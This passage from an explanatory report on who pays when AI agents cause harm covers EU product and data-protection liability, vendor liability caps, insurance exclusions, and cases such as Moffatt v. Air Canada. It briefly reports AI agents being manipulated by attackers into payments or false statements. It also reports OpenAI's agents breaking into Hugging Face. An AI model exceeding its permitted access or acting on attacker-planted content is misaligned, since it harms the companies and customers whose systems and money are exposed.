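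Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities, as under the AI Act. If the retailer substantially modified an agent and gave it to customers, the retailer could be liable for a defect it had introduced.

### Leaked data and stolen money

A shopper whose data leaked can instead claim compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If several organisations are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the victim for the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the others' shares from them. The shopper can therefore claim from the retailer and leave it to pursue the software firm.

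The EU's Court of Justice made such claims easier in 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the hacked organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. But awards can be small. In a 2024 case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over personal data. Few people would sue alone for that amount, but at that rate a claim on behalf of a million people could cost a company €100 million.

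Stolen money raises different questions because the customer may have authorised the agent that made the payment. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. In experiments, however, people rarely notice when an attacker has manipulated their agent. The bank can fairly reply that it did not choose the agent.

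### Liability caps and user-responsibility clauses

Contracts determine who pays for most losses between businesses. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms capped most claims at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's consumer terms capped them at the greater of that amount and $100. Other clauses make users responsible for what happens, including, under Anthropic's terms, everything its browser agent does.

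Suppose a retailer pays a software firm $24,000 a year for an AI assistant, and a flaw in the assistant causes a breach that costs the retailer $400,000. If the contract caps the firm's liability at 12 months of fees, the retailer can recover no more than $24,000, or 6% of its loss, even if the firm was entirely at fault. A small retailer can rarely negotiate a higher cap.

The cap also affects whether the developer fixes the flaw. In the hypothetical comparison of 10,000 customers, 100 suffer a $400,000 breach each year, and the developer's $5 million fix prevents 75% of the losses.

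| Developer's liability | Claims each year without the fix | Claims the fix would prevent | Gain or loss from making the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $40 million | $30 million | $25 million gain |
| Capped at $24,000 per customer | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $3.2 million loss |

Under the cap, the developer saves money by leaving the flaw unfixed, even though fixing it would save all parties combined $25 million. The developer might still fix it to protect its reputation, but only if customers find out about the breaches and can tell which product caused them.

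### What insurers exclude

A retailer could insure against losses it cannot recover, but some insurers have become wary of covering AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

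These exclusions matter less for a typical data breach, which a separate cyber policy usually covers. Some cyber insurers have also extended their cover. In 2024 AXA XL introduced an option for companies that build their own generative AI, which includes protection against data poisoning. The retailer should read both policies and ask its insurers whether they cover a payment that its own agent made. An insurer might argue that nobody broke into the retailer's systems, because the agent used its normal permissions.

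Insurers have a particular reason to be cautious, because one flaw in a popular model could affect many customers at once. If all 10,000 customers in the example were insured, a normal year with 100 independent breaches would cost their insurers $40 million. A single flaw that caused a breach at every customer would cost $4 billion, which premiums based on normal years would not cover.

### What courts have decided

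The best-known court cases about AI concern mistakes and harmful design, not attacks. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The same reasoning would help a customer misled by a chatbot that an attacker had manipulated, but the business might object that a criminal had supplied the false information.

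Suppliers can also face claims from people who never bought their product. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused Workday, which makes recruitment software, of discrimination. In 2024 a US federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another federal judge allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed after a teenager's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court did not issue a final ruling on whether the app was defective.

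Victims of a data breach face a further obstacle in US federal courts, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle people to damages. A shopper whose address leaked may have to wait until somebody misuses it, and then show which of several breaches exposed it.

### For and against stricter liability for developers

European politicians disagree about whether to close these gaps. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have helped them obtain evidence and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October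 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying that everyone would hold the manufacturer liable if a charger exploded.

The comparison works well for a burnt kitchen, which the Product Liability Directive already covers. Supporters have a better argument when they point to harms the directive leaves out. One is financial loss, where liability caps can make it cheaper for a developer to leave a flaw in place than to fix it. Another is harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to this period, and van Sparrentak wants a law that covers it. Stanciuc adds that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry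 out cyberattacks on their own.

Opponents say the EU already has enough rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, considers the AI Act a complete set of rules. However, the Act provides for fines and corrective measures, not compensation, and the Omnibus delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A better reason to wait is that courts have not yet applied the new Product Liability Directive, so lawmakers cannot know how much of the problem it will solve.

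Reed and colleagues object to making any one party wholly responsible, because that party would then answer for things it doesn't know about or control. Even a supplier may not know that it has created a risk. The researchers would keep the regulated business primarily responsible but also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses, funded the research.

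Full liability for developers could also make customers careless. If a software firm had to repay every false invoice, the retailer would have less reason to cap automatic payments, even though a cap costs almost nothing. To discourage this, courts could reduce the retailer's compensation if it had ignored a clear and usable safety setting. They would have to decide what counts as clear and usable, since a warning on page 200 of a manual should not protect the software firm.

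Small developers might struggle to insure against unlimited claims, and developers might publish less about their products' weaknesses for fear that future claimants would use it as evidence. Lawmakers could limit both effects by tying liability to specific failures, such as unsafe default permissions, a missing update or an undisclosed test result. A developer could then avoid liability by avoiding those failures. But if an attack got past a careful developer's defences, the victim would still have to bear the loss or recover it from somebody else.
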